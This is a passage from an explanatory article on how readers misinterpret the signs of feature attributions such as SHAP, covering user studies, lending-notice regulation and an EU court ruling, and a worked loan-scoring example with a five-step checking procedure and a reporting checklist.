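| The same, plus a more suitable explanation | 65.7% | 80.4% |

Participants couldn't use the chatbot during the test. Their answers to the other questions also improved, so they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. But the results combine three kinds of unanswerable question, so they don't show how often participants misread a sign as a direction. The test also came right after the training, and the effect may not last.

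Technical training doesn't remove the uncertainty. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to study a model that predicted who survived the Titanic. One expert read the tutorial and still wasn't sure whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. One novice took a plot to mean that men were more likely to survive, when women were. The novices relied on SHAP for nearly everything, while the experts often ignored it and ran their own analyses. On ten questions about the data and the model, the novices got 81% right and the experts 74%, but the groups were too small for this difference to mean much.

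### Noticing a faulty model

Other studies tested explanations in general, without signs. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) compared four kinds of explanation in a study of 200 participants. Feature importance was among the easiest to understand, but it led people to draw more unsupported conclusions. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

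Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an inaccurate explanation harms understanding in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. A heatmap marked the part of each curve that determined the class, but people had to work out that a peak meant one class and a dip the other. People predicted 69% of the classifications correctly when the heatmaps were in exactly the right place, compared with 50% for guessing. When only 70% of the heatmap covered the right part, accuracy fell to 54%. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could describe the pattern the AI used.

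Extra information can also make a faulty model look better. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) asked 83 people to judge whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, with help from a model. The model predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. One group saw the model's accuracy, the graduate's position on every feature, and similar graduates. This information was true but didn't reveal how the model worked. That group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the groups that saw less, and no participant fully identified what the model was doing.

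The researchers deliberately left out attributions, so the study isn't evidence against them. A correct chart would have shown that only race and gender affected the prediction. But for images, attributions may not reveal a fault. In a 2019 demonstration, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the researchers concluded that the model relied on it. The highlighting alone was weak evidence for that conclusion, because uninformative watermarks stood out almost as much in the cat-and-dog experiment by Clark and colleagues.

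### What the law requires lenders to explain

Misread signs can have consequences when lenders use attributions to choose the reasons they give rejected applicants. In the United States, Regulation B entitles these applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision, so a lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

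The commentary also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Another uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Both compare the applicant with a baseline, so they identify which factors pushed the score down but not which way the applicant should change them.

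The EU Court of Justice came closer to addressing direction in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the EU's data protection regulation entitles people in this position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out by changing the data and running the model again, but not by reading off the sign of an attribution. The Court mentioned this only as one possibility, so the ruling doesn't require every explanation to state a direction.

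### Checking one negative attribution

Suppose a bank approves loan applications that score at least 50 points. For an applicant with $n$ open credit accounts and a debt of $D$ thousand dollars, the score is

$$97 - (n-6)^2 - 2D.$$

The model gives the highest scores to people with six accounts and subtracts points for having either fewer or more. One applicant has three accounts and owes 20,000 dollars. The model starts at 97 and subtracts 9 for the accounts and 40 for the debt, so the score is 48. Applicants have six accounts and the same debt on average, and their average score is 53. The applicant's chart shows −5 for accounts and 0 for debt. The bank rejects the application and gives "number of open accounts" as the reason. An applicant who thinks this means "too many" might close one, which would lower the score further.

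**1. State the question.** The bank needs to explain why the score was below average. The applicant wants to know whether to open or close an account, and an auditor may want to know whether people with few accounts really default more often. The −5 is an answer only to the bank's question. Its sign also depends on the output being explained, because the same reason would have a plus sign in a chart of default risk.

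**2. State the baseline and the rule for absent features.** The −5 attribution uses all applicants as the baseline and the marginal rule for absent features. If the baseline is instead someone with no accounts and the same debt, the attribution is −9 + 36, or +27.

The rule also affects the attributions. Suppose the number of accounts and the debt are roughly normally distributed, with standard deviations of two accounts and 10,000 dollars and a correlation of 0.6. The conditional rule gives +3.3 for accounts and −8.3 for debt. People with only three accounts usually owe less than this applicant does, so the small number of accounts counts in the applicant's favour and the debt counts against the applicant. The bank would then have to name debt as the reason for the rejection.

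**3. The overseer can change the feature and query the model.** With four accounts, the score rises to 53 and the bank would approve the loan. With two, it falls to 41, so closing an account would be a mistake. But a new account may bring new debt. If it added 3,000 dollars, the score would be 47, lower than before. Paying off 1,000 dollars of debt would be enough to raise the score to 50, even though the bar for debt is zero.

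A second attribution method cannot replace these queries, because methods can agree with one another and still match measured effects poorly, as they did in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. For a component of a language model, the equivalent query is an intervention such as activation patching. A reliability score can help an overseer choose which gradient estimates to check first.

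**4. Repeat across retrained models.** The bank trains 20 more models with different random seeds and adds a fourth account in each. If the score rises in all 20, the bank can be 95% confident that it would rise in at least 86% of training runs. If the score falls in eight of them, the direction of the effect depends heavily on chance in training. Step 3 would still describe the bank's current model correctly, but the advice might be wrong after the next update.

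**5. Look for subgroups with opposite effects.** The overseer adds one account to the record of each of 100 randomly chosen applicants. The score rises for the 40% or so with five accounts or fewer and falls for the rest. The average change is −1, so advice based on a summary of the whole model would be wrong for this applicant.

| Step | What it helps to answer | Cost | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
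| 1. Question | Which of the three questions the reader is asking | No computation | Whether the sign answers it |
| 2. Baseline and rule | Whether the value pushed this score above or below a reference point | A new explanation for each alternative | Which comparison is appropriate |
| 3. Query | Whether a higher value would raise this applicant's score | One run of the model per change | Which features would change together in real life |
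| 4. Retraining | Whether that direction is stable across training runs | 20 training runs and 40 queries | Whether all the models share the same mistake |
| 5. Subgroups | Whether other applicants have the same direction | 200 runs for 100 applicants | What happens in very small groups |

A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of applicants. Retraining is by far the most expensive step. A bank can afford it for a small model, but it is rarely practical for a large language model.

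None of the five steps answers the auditor's question about the world. The model may subtract points for few accounts because people with few accounts really are more likely to default, because the bank's records include only the people it approved, or because the number of accounts is a suppressor. The auditor can't tell these explanations apart by querying the model further, and needs repayment data and some knowledge of what affects what. To learn whether opening an account makes people more likely to repay, the auditor would ideally use a trial that opens accounts for randomly chosen borrowers.

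### What developers should report

An overseer can't complete the second step unless the developers say how they calculated the attribution. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The table applies it to the loan example.

| Item to report | Entry for the loan example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The bank's model and its approval score, for one applicant |
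| 2. Features and display | Number of accounts and debt, shown with signs |
| 3. Baseline | All applicants |
| 4. Rule for absent features | Marginal |
| 5. Path or sampling method | Both orders of the two features |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Completeness: −5 + 0 = 48 − 53 |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity checks | Whether the attributions change when the model's weights are random |
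| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Attributions compared with measured changes in the score, and attributions of similar applicants |
| 10. Known weaknesses | A curved response, and a correlation between accounts and debt |

The second item matters for signs because developers often take absolute values, cut off small attributions or rescale them before drawing a chart. The third and fourth would let the overseer see why another chart for the same applicant shows +3.3. For tables of data with correlated features, Sarpong and Commey recommend using the marginal rule by default and discussing the conditional values when the correlation reflects a real connection between the features.

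The sanity checks in the eighth item replace the model's weights with random numbers or retrain it on shuffled answers. If the attributions barely change, they can't explain what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a method for images that modifies the gradient, failed both checks in earlier research. Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement, since a method can depend on the model and still give a sign that readers misinterpret.

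Developers could complete all ten items without testing a single sign. The ninth accepts several measures of faithfulness. One of them, infidelity, compares the changes in output that the attributions predict with the changes that occur, so a wrong sign can make the result worse. Others remove the features with the largest attributions and measure how much the output or accuracy changes. If developers rank features by absolute value, reversing every sign would leave these results unchanged. The checklist also doesn't require developers to examine retrained models or subgroups with opposite effects. A bank that follows it would give the overseer what the first two steps require, but the overseer would still have to change the number of accounts and run the model to learn that closing one would lower the score.
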